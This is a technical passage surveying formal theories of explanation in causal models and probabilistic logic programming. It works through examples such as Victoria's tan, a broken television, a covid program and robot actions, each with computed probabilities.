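Let K be the set of contexts that the asker considers possible. To grade a candidate explanation that falls short, Halpern and Pearl looked for the largest subset of K relative to which the candidate is an explanation. Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved that if such a subset exists, we can find it by removing from K every context where the candidate is true but is not a weak cause. Those contexts must be removed because each violates EX2. The others can stay because including them never makes a successful explanation fail.

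The goodness of a partial explanation is the probability of this largest set, given that the candidate is true. For Victoria's trip, the set leaves out only the context with clouds. She went to the islands in 20 of the 25 cases where she is tanned, and the trip is a weak cause in 18 of those 20, so its goodness is 18/20 = 0.9.

This matches the figure Halpern and Pearl used, the probability of sun given that she went and came back tanned. It is higher than the 0.6 in the asker's original forecast because the tan is evidence of sun.

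An explanation of degree at least α, or α-partial explanation, has a goodness of α or more. The trip therefore qualifies at α = 0.8 but not at α = 0.95. A full explanation has a goodness of 1. Halpern's 2016 revision replaced the single number with a pair, as *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) describes.

Grading partial explanations can let in irrelevant facts, and goodness alone cannot remove them. Suppose the model also records whether Victoria sneezed, and the candidate explanation is "she went to the islands and sneezed". The largest set for this candidate leaves out the contexts where she went, sneezed and found clouds, but it keeps those where she went, found clouds and did not sneeze, because the candidate is false there. The trip alone is not a weak cause in the contexts with clouds but no sneeze, so EX3 no longer excludes the sneeze as superfluous. If sneezing is independent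 of everything else, the longer explanation also has a goodness of 0.9.

### A television with no picture

We can complete the explanation of Victoria's tan by adding the sun, but Halpern and Pearl's second example has no full explanation. A television has sound but no picture. Its owner knows of only one cause, a faulty picture tube, yet the picture sometimes disappears when the tube is fine.

Let T be 1 if the tube works and P be 1 if there is a picture. The exogenous variable U0 determines whether the tube works, so T = U0. A second exogenous variable, U1, represents the unknown fault. If U1 = 0, then P = T, and if U1 = 1, then P = 0 whether or not the tube works. Halpern and Pearl's labels for the contexts do not always fit these equations, so the table follows the equations. The probabilities are again illustrative.

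| What is wrong | U0 | U1 | Probability, given no picture | Is the faulty tube a weak cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tube only | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | yes |
| tube and unknown fault | 0 | 1 | 0.07 | no |
| unknown fault only | 1 | 1 | 0.30 | not true here |

When both faults are present, a new tube would not restore the picture, and a contingency cannot switch off the unknown fault because contingencies change only endogenous variables. The faulty tube therefore fails EX2. In the third context, the model's only cause of the missing picture is the missing picture itself, which EX4 excludes because the owner already knows about it. So the missing picture has no full explanation, and the faulty tube is a partial explanation with goodness 0.63 / 0.70 = 0.9.

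Halpern and Pearl got the same 0.9 from a probability of 0.1 that both faults are present. This is correct only if 0.1 is the probability of the second fault given that the tube is faulty. If both faults are present in 10% of all cases with no picture, and the tube alone is faulty in 60%, the goodness is 60/70, or about 0.86.

We can add an endogenous variable I that copies the unknown fault, so that I = U1. "I = 1" is then a weak cause in both contexts where it is true. In the one with two faults, the picture depends on I under the contingency that the tube works. Since "I = 1" is also false in the first context, it is a full explanation. The faulty tube becomes a full explanation too, because a contingency can now set I to 0. The goodness of the faulty tube as an explanation rises from 0.9 to 1, even though adding I gives no new information about televisions.

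Making the weather and the salon exogenous in Victoria's case has the opposite effect. The trip is then no longer a weak cause of her tan in the context where she both found sun and went to a salon. Its goodness drops to 15/20 = 0.75, and her tan has no full explanation.

Halpern and Pearl thought that people often create explanations by naming things, as when they introduce gods to explain what they otherwise can't, or when doctors name a cluster of symptoms. Their definition cannot be used to distinguish a discovered cause from a mere label. But adding I to a causal model commits the modeller to the claim that the picture would come back if someone set I to 0 while the tube was working. A technician who finds the loose connection can test this claim. If nobody can say what setting I to 0 would involve, the name adds very little.

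### Oxygen and the falling barometer

Besides its goodness, an explanation can be measured by its probability, given that the outcome occurred, and by its explanatory power, which depends on what the asker believed before learning of the outcome. Halpern and Pearl define explanatory power as the prior probability, given the candidate, that the outcome occurs and the candidate is a weak cause of it. Eiter and Lukasiewicz use "explanatory power" as another name for goodness, but the two are different quantities here.

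| Candidate | Goodness | Probability | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She went to the islands | 18/20 = 0.9 | 20/25 = 0.8 | 18/30 = 0.6 |
| She went and it was sunny | 18/18 = 1 | 18/25 = 0.72 | 18/18 = 1 |
| She went to a salon | 10/10 = 1 | 10/25 = 0.4 | 10/10 = 1 |

Adding the sun to the explanation raises its goodness and explanatory power but lowers its probability, because a more detailed claim can be wrong in more ways.

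Goodness and probability are not enough to judge a partial explanation, as the role of oxygen in a forest fire shows. EX4 rules out oxygen as an explanation for someone who already knows it was present. If she thinks there is a slight chance that some other gas fed the fire, "there was oxygen" becomes a very good partial explanation and is almost certainly true, but it is useless as an answer. If either match is enough to start the fire and each arsonist had a 1% chance of dropping one, the probability of a fire given oxygen is 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02. Given that arsonist 1 dropped a match, it is close to 1. Oxygen therefore has an explanatory power of about 0.02, while the match's is close to 1.

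The idea of measuring explanations against earlier beliefs comes from *A Pragmatic Approach to Explanations* (Gärdenfors, 1980). In his account, we ask for explanations of things that surprised us, and an explanation makes the outcome less surprising. We imagine the asker's beliefs without the knowledge that the outcome occurred. A fact she does not yet know explains the outcome if learning it would make the outcome more probable given those beliefs.

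Gärdenfors measured explanatory power by how much the probability rises. Chajewska and Halpern (2013), in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, first presented in 1997, preferred the ratio of the new probability to the old. A rise from 0.500001 to 0.51 and one from 0.000001 to 0.01 are equally large, but the first multiplies the probability by about 1.02 and the second by 10,000.

Gärdenfors's account works well for the oxygen example but less well for a barometer. Suppose a weather front arrives on 20% of days, and it rains on exactly those days. The barometer falls on 95% of days with a front and on 5% of other days. The probability of rain is 0.2, but given a falling barometer it is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.04) ≈ 0.83. The falling barometer therefore counts as a powerful explanation of the rain, although forcing its needle up would not stop the rain. Halpern and Pearl gave it an explanatory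 power of 0 because it is not a cause of the rain in any context.

For Victoria's trip, Gärdenfors's approach compares the prior probability of a tan, 25/60 ≈ 0.42, with its probability given the trip, 20/30 ≈ 0.67. Halpern and Pearl get 0.6 instead of 0.67 because they exclude the two cases where she went on the trip but got her tan at a salon. In general, their measure of explanatory power is goodness multiplied by the probability of the outcome given the candidate explanation, here 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.6, so it combines a causal test with Gärdenfors's test of surprise.

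Chajewska and Halpern also noticed that a falling barometer explains why a forecaster *believes* that a storm is coming, because seeing the barometer fall caused the belief. Similarly, a symptom can explain why a doctor diagnosed a disease, though not why the patient has it.

### The most probable state of the world

Much early work in AI defined the best explanation of an observation as the most probable state of the world given that observation, and did not account for surprise. Pearl defined this "most probable explanation" in the 1980s, before his work with Halpern.

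The most probable explanation can change when the modeller adds irrelevant detail, as an example from Pearl shows. Given his symptoms, a patient has a probability of 0.8 of being healthy and 0.2 of having a fatal disease, so the best explanation is that he is healthy. The modeller then adds eight equally likely holidays that he might take next year if he is healthy. Each combination of good health and a holiday has a probability of 0.1, so the fatal disease, at 0.2, becomes the most probable state of the world. Allowing incomplete descriptions would avoid this, but then the vaguest description would always be chosen, because a set of states is at least as probable as any one of its members.

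Even with a fixed level of detail, the most probable state may not account for the observation. In an example from Chajewska and Halpern, a bag holds 99 coins that land heads nine times out of ten and one that lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets tails.

| Type of coin | Prior probability | Probability of tails with this coin | Ratio to the overall probability of tails (0.108) | Probability after seeing tails |
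|---|---|---|---|---|
| biased towards heads | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| biased towards tails | 0.01 | 0.9 | 8.33 | 0.08 |

The most probable answer is a coin biased towards heads, but that coin makes tails less likely than it was before the draw. Gärdenfors's measure ranks the rare coin higher, which accounts for the tails well but is probably not the coin that was drawn. By Bayes' rule, the last column is the prior probability times the ratio, so ranking by the most probable state takes into account both how likely a coin was to be drawn and how well it accounts for the tails.

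Chajewska and Halpern thought this multiplication lost too much information. They kept both numbers and called one explanation better than another only if it is at least as good on each. This rule removes Victoria's sneeze, which makes the explanation less probable without adding explanatory power. But it cannot rank the two coins, or choose between "she went to the islands" and "she went and it was sunny". Halpern and Pearl did not resolve this problem either, and listed it for further work.

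### When the asker does not know the mechanism

So far, the asker has known the equations. In Halpern and Pearl's general definition, an explanation also includes a statement ψ about how the world works, and EX2 applies only to situations whose causal model agrees with ψ.

In the paresis example, a patient develops the disease only with both long-standing syphilis and a disposition to paresis, which is an exogenous variable. Suppose the asker also considers a second model possible, in which the disposition alone produces paresis. The possible situations are then the correct model with syphilis and the second model with or without it. "The patient had syphilis" fails as an explanation on its own, because in the second model with syphilis it is true but not a cause. It succeeds when paired with a ψ that describes the correct model, because EX2 then applies only to that model.

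Most people would accept syphilis as an explanation of a patient's paresis, even though few patients with syphilis develop paresis. If 5% did, the explanatory power of syphilis under the correct model would be only 0.05, but its goodness would be 1, since nobody gets paresis without syphilis. Syphilis would not count as an explanation under an account that requires explanations to make the outcome probable.

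The statement ψ can also include probabilities, such as "with probability 0.9, working with asbestos causes lung cancer". Chajewska and Halpern argued that we find the statistics in Gärdenfors's own asbestos example persuasive only because we assume a causal link. The statement "a storm follows 70% of the time when the barometer falls" has the same form, but few people would accept it as an explanation of a storm.

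### Choosing what to tell the listener

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, approach the unresolved trade-off by asking what an explanation does for the listener. They keep EX1 but do not require EX2, EX3 or EX4. They still expect good explanations to have similar features, because these usually help the listener.

In their model, the listener assigns a probability to each possible situation and must make a choice whose payoff depends on the situation. "Because X" means that X was an actual cause of the outcome. A literal listener discards every situation where this is false. The speaker knows the real situation and chooses the message that maximizes the literal listener's payoff minus a penalty for long or difficult messages. A more sophisticated listener also considers why the speaker chose this message over the others. The goodness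 of an explanation is this second listener's payoff after hearing it, minus the payoff without it. This measure is unrelated to Halpern and Pearl's goodness.

On this account, Victoria's trip is a good answer. "Because she went to the Canary Islands" is true in only 18 of the 25 cases, and it was sunny in all 18. The word "because" therefore lets the listener infer that it was sunny, which Halpern and Pearl had to add as a separate fact.

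A known fact can also be informative. Bob arrives late and finds Charlie cross. He knows that being late is part of the reason, but thinks it equally likely that Charlie is or isn't also upset about a forgotten birthday. He gains 1 point for the right apology and loses 1 for the wrong one, so guessing earns him 0 on average. If a friend says "because you were late", Bob can infer that the birthday did not matter, since the friend would otherwise have mentioned it, and he earns 1 point by apologizing correctly. EX4 rules out the friend's answer as an explanation because Bob already knew he was late.

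Another example has the same structure as the forest fire that either match can start. Two roommates each drank some of Bob's milk, and either one could have emptied the carton enough for him to notice. EX3 rejects an answer that names both. But Bob wants to confront everyone responsible, and gets 1 point for confronting both and 0 for confronting only one. If he hears only that Charlie, one of the roommates, drank the milk and takes this literally, confronting one and confronting both look equally good to him, so he earns 0.5 on average. Naming both raises his average score by 0.5, so the speaker should do so unless the penalty for a longer answer is greater than that.

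Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener will do with an answer. For such cases, Harding and colleagues use a "manipulation game", in which the listener picks a variable and gets a score equal to the probability that changing it would change the outcome. Suppose a fire needs both a thatched roof (probability 0.1) and a drought (probability 0.6). Changing the roof makes a difference whenever there is a drought, so the roof scores 0.6, while the drought scores only 0.1. The speaker should therefore cite the rarer condition. If either condition is enough, the roof scores 0.4 and the drought 0.9, so the speaker should cite the more common one. Psychologists have found the same pattern in the causes people mention. The game also explains why oxygen is a poor answer, since removing it would matter only in the roughly 2% of cases where someone drops a match.

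This treats the trade-off more convincingly than a fixed formula would, because a friend planning a holiday and a friend looking for a tanning salon want different answers about Victoria. But the modeller must supply payoffs, and the results can be sensitive to them. In one of the paper's examples, Bob wonders whether to replace his thatched roof after a nearby house has burned down. He considers four causal models equally likely: the thatch alone, the drought alone, both together, or either one. Keeping the roof loses him 1 point if thatch can cause fires and gains him 1 if it cannot, while replacing it scores 0. Before hearing any explanation, he expects −0.5 from keeping the roof, so a perfectly rational Bob would replace it. If he takes answers literally, neither "because of the thatch" nor "because of the drought" changes that decision. The thatch answer is more useful only if Bob sometimes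 chooses the worse option, as the model allows.

This measure of goodness also doesn't require an explanation to be true. Suppose the thatch alone caused the fire. The false answer "because of the thatch and the drought together" gives a literal Bob as much reason to replace his roof as the true answer does, so his payoff is the same. Halpern and Pearl's definition doesn't require truth either, but adding one condition to it fixes the problem. To fix it for this measure, the modeller would have to restrict the speaker to true messages or add decisions for which the difference matters.

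Harding and colleagues also assume a fully informed and cooperative speaker, which is a strong assumption when a company explains its own decision to a customer. They also assume that all the situations the listener considers share the same variables. Their model therefore cannot represent what happens when the television's owner learns of a component he didn't know existed, although they think explanations are often most useful when they introduce something new.

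## Who has covid: explanation as a set of chance outcomes

The friend who explains Victoria's suntan names an event, her trip to the islands. For Poole, an explanation is a set of chance outcomes that, together with the rules of a logic program, implies the event being explained. He developed this idea in stages during the 1990s. Poole recalls that he began with Theorist, a system for reasoning from assumptions. An agent could choose its own assumptions in one kind of reasoning, and an adversary chose them in another. He then let nature choose them, with probabilities.

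*Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks* (Poole, 1993) named the result after Horn clauses, which are simple rules without negation, and used the same definition of explanation as the wet-shoes example. Its example is a chain of three inverters, electronic gates that turn "on" into "off" and "off" into "on". Each gate works with probability 0.95, is shorted with probability 0.03, and is blown with probability 0.02. A shorted gate outputs its input unchanged, and a blown gate always outputs "off". The input to the chain is equally likely to be "on" or "off".

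If the input is off and all three gates work, the output is on. Suppose instead that the input and output are both off. This observation has eight explanations, and all of them include the input being off.

| Rest of the explanation | Prior probability | Probability given the observation |
|---|---|---|
| one gate shorted, the other two working (three explanations) | 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.95² = 0.01354 each | 0.226 each |
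| gate 3 blown | 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 | 0.167 |
| gate 1 blown, gates 2 and 3 working | 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.95² = 0.00903 | 0.151 |
| two or three faults at once (three explanations) | 0.00032 in total | 0.005 in total |

The explanation with gate 3 blown leaves out gates 1 and 2, because a blown gate outputs "off" whatever it receives. The eight prior probabilities add up to 0.05996, which is the probability of the observation. We can add them only because no two explanations can be true together. To guarantee this, Poole required that two rules with the same conclusion never apply at once.

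He dropped that requirement in the independent choice logic, which also allows negation in the rules. *The Independent Choice Logic for modelling multiple agents under uncertainty* (Poole, 1997) defined the logic in terms of possible worlds. His paper on abduction, written by 1998 and published in a journal in 2000, defined explanation in that logic.

### What a composite choice guarantees

A composite choice, which selects results from some of the alternatives, is true in every world whose total choice contains it. Poole builds three definitions on this:

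- An **explanation** of an outcome is a composite choice that entails it, which means that the outcome is true in every world where the composite choice is true.
- A **minimal explanation** is an explanation with no proper subset that is also an explanation.
- A **covering set** is a set of explanations such that at least one of them is true in every world where the outcome is true.

Under this definition, adding any consistent choice to an explanation produces another explanation, so explanations can include irrelevant choices unless we require them to be minimal. A covering set of explanations describes exactly the worlds where the outcome occurs, and is usually much shorter than a list of those worlds.

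An outcome can have far fewer minimal explanations than there are worlds. Suppose we want to model n yes-or-no variables that may depend on each other in any way. Poole's alternatives must be independent, so this takes 2ⁿ − 1 of them. Five variables need 31 alternatives, which produce 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) worlds, but an outcome has at most 32 minimal explanations, each with at most five choices.

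Entailment is different from derivation. To see what a composite choice derives, we add it to the rules and work out what follows, counting anything we cannot derive as false. Poole shows the difference with two alternatives, {a, b} and {c, d}, and two rules:

- g1 ← a and c
- g1 ← b and c

We cannot derive g1 from c alone, because one rule also needs a and the other also needs b. But every world contains either a or b, and in both cases c is enough to make g1 true, so c entails g1. Suppose a stamped letter arrives whether van A or van B carries it, and one of them must carry it. Then "it had a stamp" explains why the letter arrived, and we don't need to know which van carried it.

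Poole defines explanation by entailment, so {c} is the only minimal explanation of g1. His earlier paper *Exploiting the Rule Structure for Decision Making within the Independent Choice Logic* (2013, first presented in 1995) uses derivation instead and considers only explanations without negation. By that definition, the explanations are {a, c} and {b, c}, and each includes a van that made no difference.

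Entailment is also safer than derivation once a program can use negation. Poole says that a composite choice entails whatever it derives, but his own example contradicts this. If we add only c to the rules, we cannot derive g1, so g1 counts as false. This means c derives "not g1" even though it entails g1. A definition based on derivation would accept the stamp as an explanation of why the letter did not arrive.

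Poole's procedure finds explanations by working backwards through the rules. A result from the choice space explains itself, and a stated fact needs no choices. If a conclusion has several rules, the procedure collects the explanations from each. If a rule has several conditions, it combines an explanation of each condition and discards inconsistent combinations. This always produces a covering set, but for g1 it finds {a, c} and {b, c} rather than {c}. A further step merges them. If every result in an alternative appears in some explanation, we can join those explanations and delete the alternative's results.

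The merging step can also add explanations. Suppose van A delivers letters with a stamp, and van B delivers letters with a postcode. The procedure finds "van A and a stamp" and "van B and a postcode". Merging adds "a stamp and a postcode", which guarantees arrival whichever van carries the letter. The first two explanations already cover every world where the letter arrives, but a sender who cannot choose the van would find the third the most useful.

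### Two ways to explain an infection

*Explaining Explanations in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2024) gives a small program about covid. Someone with a positive PCR test has covid with probability 0.9. Someone who has had contact with an infected person gets covid with probability 0.4, flu with probability 0.3 and neither with probability 0.3. Persons 1 and 2 have tested positive, and person 1 has had contact with person 2. The query is whether person 1 has covid.

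In Poole's format, three alternatives matter for this query:

- {T1, not T1}, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, for whether the test rule yields covid for person 1
- {T2, not T2}, with the same probabilities, for person 2
- {C, F, N}, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, for whether contact with an infected person 2 gives person 1 covid, flu or neither

We now work backwards from "person 1 has covid". The test rule yields it if person 1 tested positive, which is a stated fact, and T1 holds. This gives the composite choice {T1}, with probability 0.9. The contact rule yields it if the two met, person 2 has covid and C holds. The meeting is a stated fact, but we have to derive person 2's infection from their positive test, which requires T2. This gives {T2, C}, with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

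The two probabilities add up to 1.26, so the sum cannot be the probability that person 1 has covid. It double-counts the worlds where both explanations are true.

| T1 | T2 and C | Probability | Person 1 has covid |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.324 | yes |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576 | yes |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036 | yes |
| false | false | 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064 | no |

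The answer is 0.324 + 0.576 + 0.036 = 0.936. Subtracting the overlap from the sum of the two probabilities gives the same result, 0.9 + 0.36 − 0.324 = 0.936. With n explanations, this kind of formula has up to 2ⁿ − 1 terms, which soon becomes impractical.

Poole instead splits explanations until no two can be true together. We keep {T1} and split {T2, C} into a version with T1 and a version without it. The version with T1 is redundant, since {T1} already covers it. This leaves {T1} and {not T1, T2, C}, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.036, which we can now add. *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) uses the same notions of composite choice and covering set. According to that paper, the systems ProbLog and PITA also compute probabilities by finding a covering set and making its members mutually incompatible.

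Once we know that person 1 has covid, we divide each explanation's probability by 0.936. {T1} then has a probability of 0.9 / 0.936 ≈ 0.96, and {T2, C} has a probability of 0.36 / 0.936 ≈ 0.38. These probabilities add up to more than 1 because both explanations can be true at once, which happens with probability 0.324 / 0.936 ≈ 0.35.

Splitting explanations into mutually incompatible pieces preserves their total probability but can change the probability reported for each one. The split version of the contact explanation, {not T1, T2, C}, has a probability of only 0.036 / 0.936 ≈ 0.04. If we had kept {T2, C} whole and split {T1} instead, the contact explanation would have stayed at 0.38. So a system that reports the pieces as explanations can make contact look ten times less likely, depending on which explanation it splits. Someone deciding whether to warn person 2 needs the unsplit probability,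 0.38.

### Explaining why something did not happen

People also ask why something did not happen. In most abductive logic programming, if we can derive an outcome only by making assumptions, its absence needs no assumptions and so gets no explanation. Poole instead checks in each world whether the outcome occurs. The explanations of an outcome describe the worlds where it occurs, so the explanations of its absence must describe all the other worlds.

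He constructs them with duals. A dual of a set of composite choices is a composite choice that conflicts with every member of the set, meaning that for each member, it contains a different result from one of the alternatives that member uses. His example has two alternatives, {a, b, c} and {d, e, f}, which produce nine worlds. Suppose an outcome has the explanations {a, d} and {b, e}.

| | d | e | f |
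|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | occurs | absent | absent |
| **b** | absent | occurs | absent |
| **c** | absent | absent | absent |

A dual must contain b or c instead of a, or e or f instead of d, to conflict with {a, d}. It must contain a, c, d or f to conflict with {b, e}. We therefore need sets that contain at least one element from both {b, c, e, f} and {a, c, d, f}. Such a set is called a hitting set, and Poole adapts an algorithm that Raymond Reiter developed for diagnosing faults to find these sets.

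The algorithm pairs each result in one list with each result in the other, which makes 16 pairs. Six of them, such as b with a, are inconsistent because they take two results from the same alternative. One pair is c with c, which is just {c}, and another is {f}. Six more contain c or f plus a superfluous result. This leaves {c}, {f}, {b, d} and {a, e}, which cover exactly the seven worlds in the table where the outcome is absent.

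The same method explains why person 1 might not have covid. The explanations of infection are {T1} and {T2, C}. Every dual must therefore contain "not T1", together with "not T2", F or N:

- {not T1, not T2}, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01
- {not T1, F}, with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03
- {not T1, N}, with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03

These add up to 0.07. The overlap between the first and the other two has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.006, so the probability of no covid is 0.07 − 0.006 = 0.064, which matches 1 − 0.936.

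Since absences have explanations, they can serve as conditions in further rules. In a longer example of Poole's, a robot fetches a key that may be slippery. The modeller writes only ordinary rules about keys and grips. The key is slippery after two steps only if it started slippery and stayed so both times, so there is one explanation, made up of three choices. There are three explanations for why the key isn't slippery, because any one of those choices could have gone the other way. The robot can drop a slippery key by losing its grip, or a dry one by fumbling, so dropping the key has four explanations. Not dropping it also has four. These contribute to four explanations of why the robot is still carrying the key a step later, and nine of why it isn't, the simplest being that it never reached the place where the key was.

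### Decisions as part of an explanation

In the 1997 version of the logic, either nature (chance) or an agent (a person or machine) controls each alternative. The results in nature's alternatives have fixed probabilities. An agent picks results from its own alternatives, possibly at random, and its strategy gives the probability of each result.

Poole illustrates this with a penalty kick. The kicker and the goalie each go left or right at the same time. They face each other, so if both go to their own right, the ball and the goalie go to opposite sides. The probability of a goal is 0.9 if both go right or both go left, 0.1 if the kicker goes left and the goalie right, and 0.2 if the kicker goes right and the goalie left. A goal therefore has four explanations, each made up of one choice by the kicker, one by the goalie and one by nature.

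The explanations exist before anyone specifies a strategy, but they have probabilities only once the strategies are specified. Poole finds a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. The kicker goes right with probability 8/15 and the goalie goes right with probability 7/15.

| Kicker | Goalie | Probability of this explanation | Probability given a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
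| right | right | 8/15 × 7/15 × 0.9 = 0.224 | 0.43 |
| left | left | 7/15 × 8/15 × 0.9 = 0.224 | 0.43 |
| right | left | 8/15 × 8/15 × 0.2 = 0.057 | 0.11 |
| left | right | 7/15 × 7/15 × 0.1 = 0.022 | 0.04 |

So "the kicker went right, the goalie went right and the shot went in" can explain a goal. The definition treats these three choices alike, and it gives no reason to credit the kicker rather than blame the goalie.

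An explanation can also show that a decision made no difference. In one of the 1995 examples, an agent chooses between two actions, and its payoff depends on that choice and several facts about the world. For one combination of three facts, the payoff is 4 whichever action the agent takes, so the explanation of that payoff contains the three facts and no decision. Poole uses this to save computation, since a planner then has nothing to optimize, but the explanation would also be a good answer for someone wondering whether they should have acted differently.

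### What a list of choices leaves out

Some researchers call an entire total choice an explanation, as in the search for the most probable state of the world. Vidal objects that a total choice includes irrelevant results. With the rule instances he considers in his covid program, a total choice fixes five results, and there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 72 total choices. Person 1 has covid in 42 of them. Each of the 42 includes a result for person 3's test and one for a meeting between persons 2 and 3, though neither event took place.

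Composite choices such as {T1} and {T2, C} remove this clutter. Vidal also objects that even these do not show why the query is true. {T2, C} contains two chance outcomes, but not the positive test, the meeting or the steps from one infection to the other. A reader with the program can reconstruct those steps, but a patient can't.

His remedy is to present each explanation as a proof tree. The query is at the top, and below each statement are the conditions of the rule that yields it. The choices appear only where a rule depends on the absence of something, because the tree would otherwise be incomplete there.

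To illustrate this, Vidal extends the program so that contact can infect person 1 only if person 1 is not protected. An FFP2 mask protects people, and so does vaccination if they are not vulnerable. People wear an FFP2 mask with probability 0.3, a surgical mask with 0.4, a cloth mask with 0.1 and no mask with 0.2. They are vaccinated with probability 0.8 and young with probability 0.2. Anyone who isn't young is vulnerable with probability 0.6.

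Poole's method gives nine minimal explanations for "person 1 is not protected". Three combine no vaccination with one of the three other mask results, and six combine vulnerability with one of those mask results and one of the two age groups that are not young. Vidal gives the total as twelve in one place, but nine is correct and matches his later count. If a rule required two people to be unprotected, there would be 9 × 9 = 81 combinations.

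Vidal replaces these lists with choice expressions, which combine choices using "and", "or" and "not". The nine explanations become "no FFP2 mask and not vaccinated, or no FFP2 mask and vulnerable and not young". He proves that such expressions obey the usual laws of Boolean algebra, so a program can simplify them, and that his method for constructing proofs finds a covering set of explanations. The contact explanation then becomes:

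- Person 1 has covid, because
  - person 1 had contact with person 2,
  - person 2 has covid, because person 2's PCR test was positive, and
  - person 1 was not protected, because person 1 wore no FFP2 mask and was not vaccinated, or wore no FFP2 mask, was vulnerable and was not young.

This tree's probability follows from the numbers above. Person 1 is vulnerable with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so vaccination protects them with probability 0.8 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.416. They have neither kind of protection with probability 0.7 × (1 − 0.416) = 0.4088. Multiplying by the earlier 0.36 gives 0.147168, the figure Vidal gives. The other tree, whose only reason is person 1's own positive test, has a probability of 0.9.

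Vidal proposes showing the trees in order of probability, with wording that the programmer supplies and details that users can unfold. But both figures are prior probabilities. The probability that person 1 has covid is now 0.9147, so the figures should rise to 0.98 and 0.16 for a doctor who already knows that person 1 is infected. Vidal lists handling observed evidence as future work.

Unlike Poole's definition, the trees also don't show when a choice is irrelevant. Each tree follows one derivation, so the stamped letter would get two trees, one for each van, even though the van didn't matter. Vidal uses Poole's entailment-based definition for sets of choices, but the user sees something closer to the older definition based on derivation.

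### Trees without users

Vidal published no tool or user study with this proposal, and wrote that a practical evaluation would first require software. It is therefore unknown whether people understand the trees better than lists of choices. A tool called *xgen* produces explanations for ProbLog programs, but it follows an earlier approach. *Explanations as Programs in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (Vidal, 2022) introduced that approach, in which each explanation is a small program and users choose which statements stay visible. This approach does not handle negation, so it could not explain why person 1 was unprotected.

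In later work, *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025) measure the quality of an explanation against a probabilistic model of what the human user believes, and test their algorithms on benchmarks. Tree-like explanations are more common in answer set programming, a related kind of logic programming that usually has no probabilities. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (2026) describes one method that first computes a minimal set of assumptions and then builds a justification graph from it, much as Vidal adds trees to choices.

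Other researchers have asked when the rules of such a program represent causes. *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge* (2026) extends a causal interpretation, with interventions, to ProbLog programs, and *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) addresses what would have happened otherwise. The question matters for Vidal's trees because he describes them as having a causal structure, and one of them gives a positive test as the reason person 1 has covid.

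If we read the original covid program causally, it makes a false prediction. Without a positive test, person 1 has covid with probability 0.36, from contact alone. If someone forges a positive result, the program raises this probability to 0.936, even though a forged result can't make person 1 ill. The chance outcome T1 is also hard to interpret. It can't mean "the test was right", because a positive test is also right in worlds where T1 fails but contact infects person 1.

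The rule is a reasonable guide to what a doctor should believe, but it goes from evidence to disease, like inferring a flagpole's height from its shadow. A modeller who wants causal explanations would reverse it, so that infection produces a positive test with some probability. The test result would then need explaining, and the tree for person 1's infection would have to include contact or some other source of the virus.

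## A robot that can hold one object: both definitions on one model

If every rule of a logic program runs from cause to effect, unlike the test rule in the covid program, we can use the same program to find both which choices entail an outcome and which events caused it. Finzi and Lukasiewicz worked out how to do this for programs that describe mobile robots. They wanted to give Poole's logic notions of cause and explanation like those of Halpern and Pearl, and to give causal models explicit actions and general rules that apply to any object at any time.

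### From choices to equations and back

They turn a logic program into a causal model as follows:

- Each alternative in the choice space becomes an exogenous variable, whose possible values are the results in that alternative.
- Every other statement about particular objects and times, such as "the robot is carrying object 1 at time 2", becomes an endogenous variable that is either true or false.
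- The rules for a statement become its equation. The statement is true if all the conditions of at least one of its rules hold, and false otherwise.
- Each context has the same probability as the corresponding total choice.

A statement without any rules is false in every context, though an intervention can still make it true. A single rule can contribute to many equations. In one of Finzi and Lukasiewicz's rules, the robot carries an object at the next time step if the two are in the same place and the robot tries to pick the object up and succeeds. The programmer writes this rule once, but the causal model needs a separate equation for each object and each time. Since time has no end, the model has infinitely many endogenous variables, but Finzi and Lukasiewicz consider only causes with finitely many facts.

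The reverse translation works for causal models whose endogenous variables each take the value 0 or 1. Each exogenous variable becomes an alternative. For each endogenous variable, we write rules for the cases where its equation gives 1, and negation as failure covers the cases where it gives 0.

Translating a causal model back into Poole's format may violate his requirement of independence, because the model's exogenous variables may depend on each other. Finzi and Lukasiewicz avoid the problem by allowing any probability distribution over the total choices, not just product distributions. To use Poole's format, the modeller would have to rebuild the dependent variables from independent alternatives, and may need many more alternatives.

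The translation preserves what happens in every world, but the two kinds of explanation still disagree. Choices become exogenous variables, which a causal explanation cannot include, so no fact can appear in both.

In one of Finzi and Lukasiewicz's examples, the two definitions give very different answers. A robot tries to pick up an object at time 0 and again at time 1. The first attempt may fail, but the second always works. The question is why the robot is carrying an object at time 2. It carries one in both possible worlds, so under Poole's definition the only minimal explanation is the empty composite choice, which makes no assumptions. The causal explanation is that the robot was already carrying the object at time 1. This is a weak cause wherever it is true, because under the contingency that the second attempt fails, the robot has the object at time 2 only if it had it at time 1.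 The asker doesn't know whether it is true, since the first attempt might have failed.

### The robot's own actions as causes

A robot's actions can enter the causal model in two ways. The modeller can add each action to the program as a fact before translating the program. The action then becomes an endogenous variable, so an intervention can override it and a cause can include it. Alternatively, the modeller can translate the program first and then fix the actions by intervention. This removes them from the model, so we can no longer ask what would have happened without them, and no cause can include them.

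Finzi and Lukasiewicz use a "waiting collector" example to illustrate how actions can serve as facts. A robot waits at time 0 and tries to pick up an object at time 1. An attempt at time 0 would have succeeded, but the one at time 1 fails, so the robot has nothing at time 2. They report that waiting is an actual cause of the robot not having the object.

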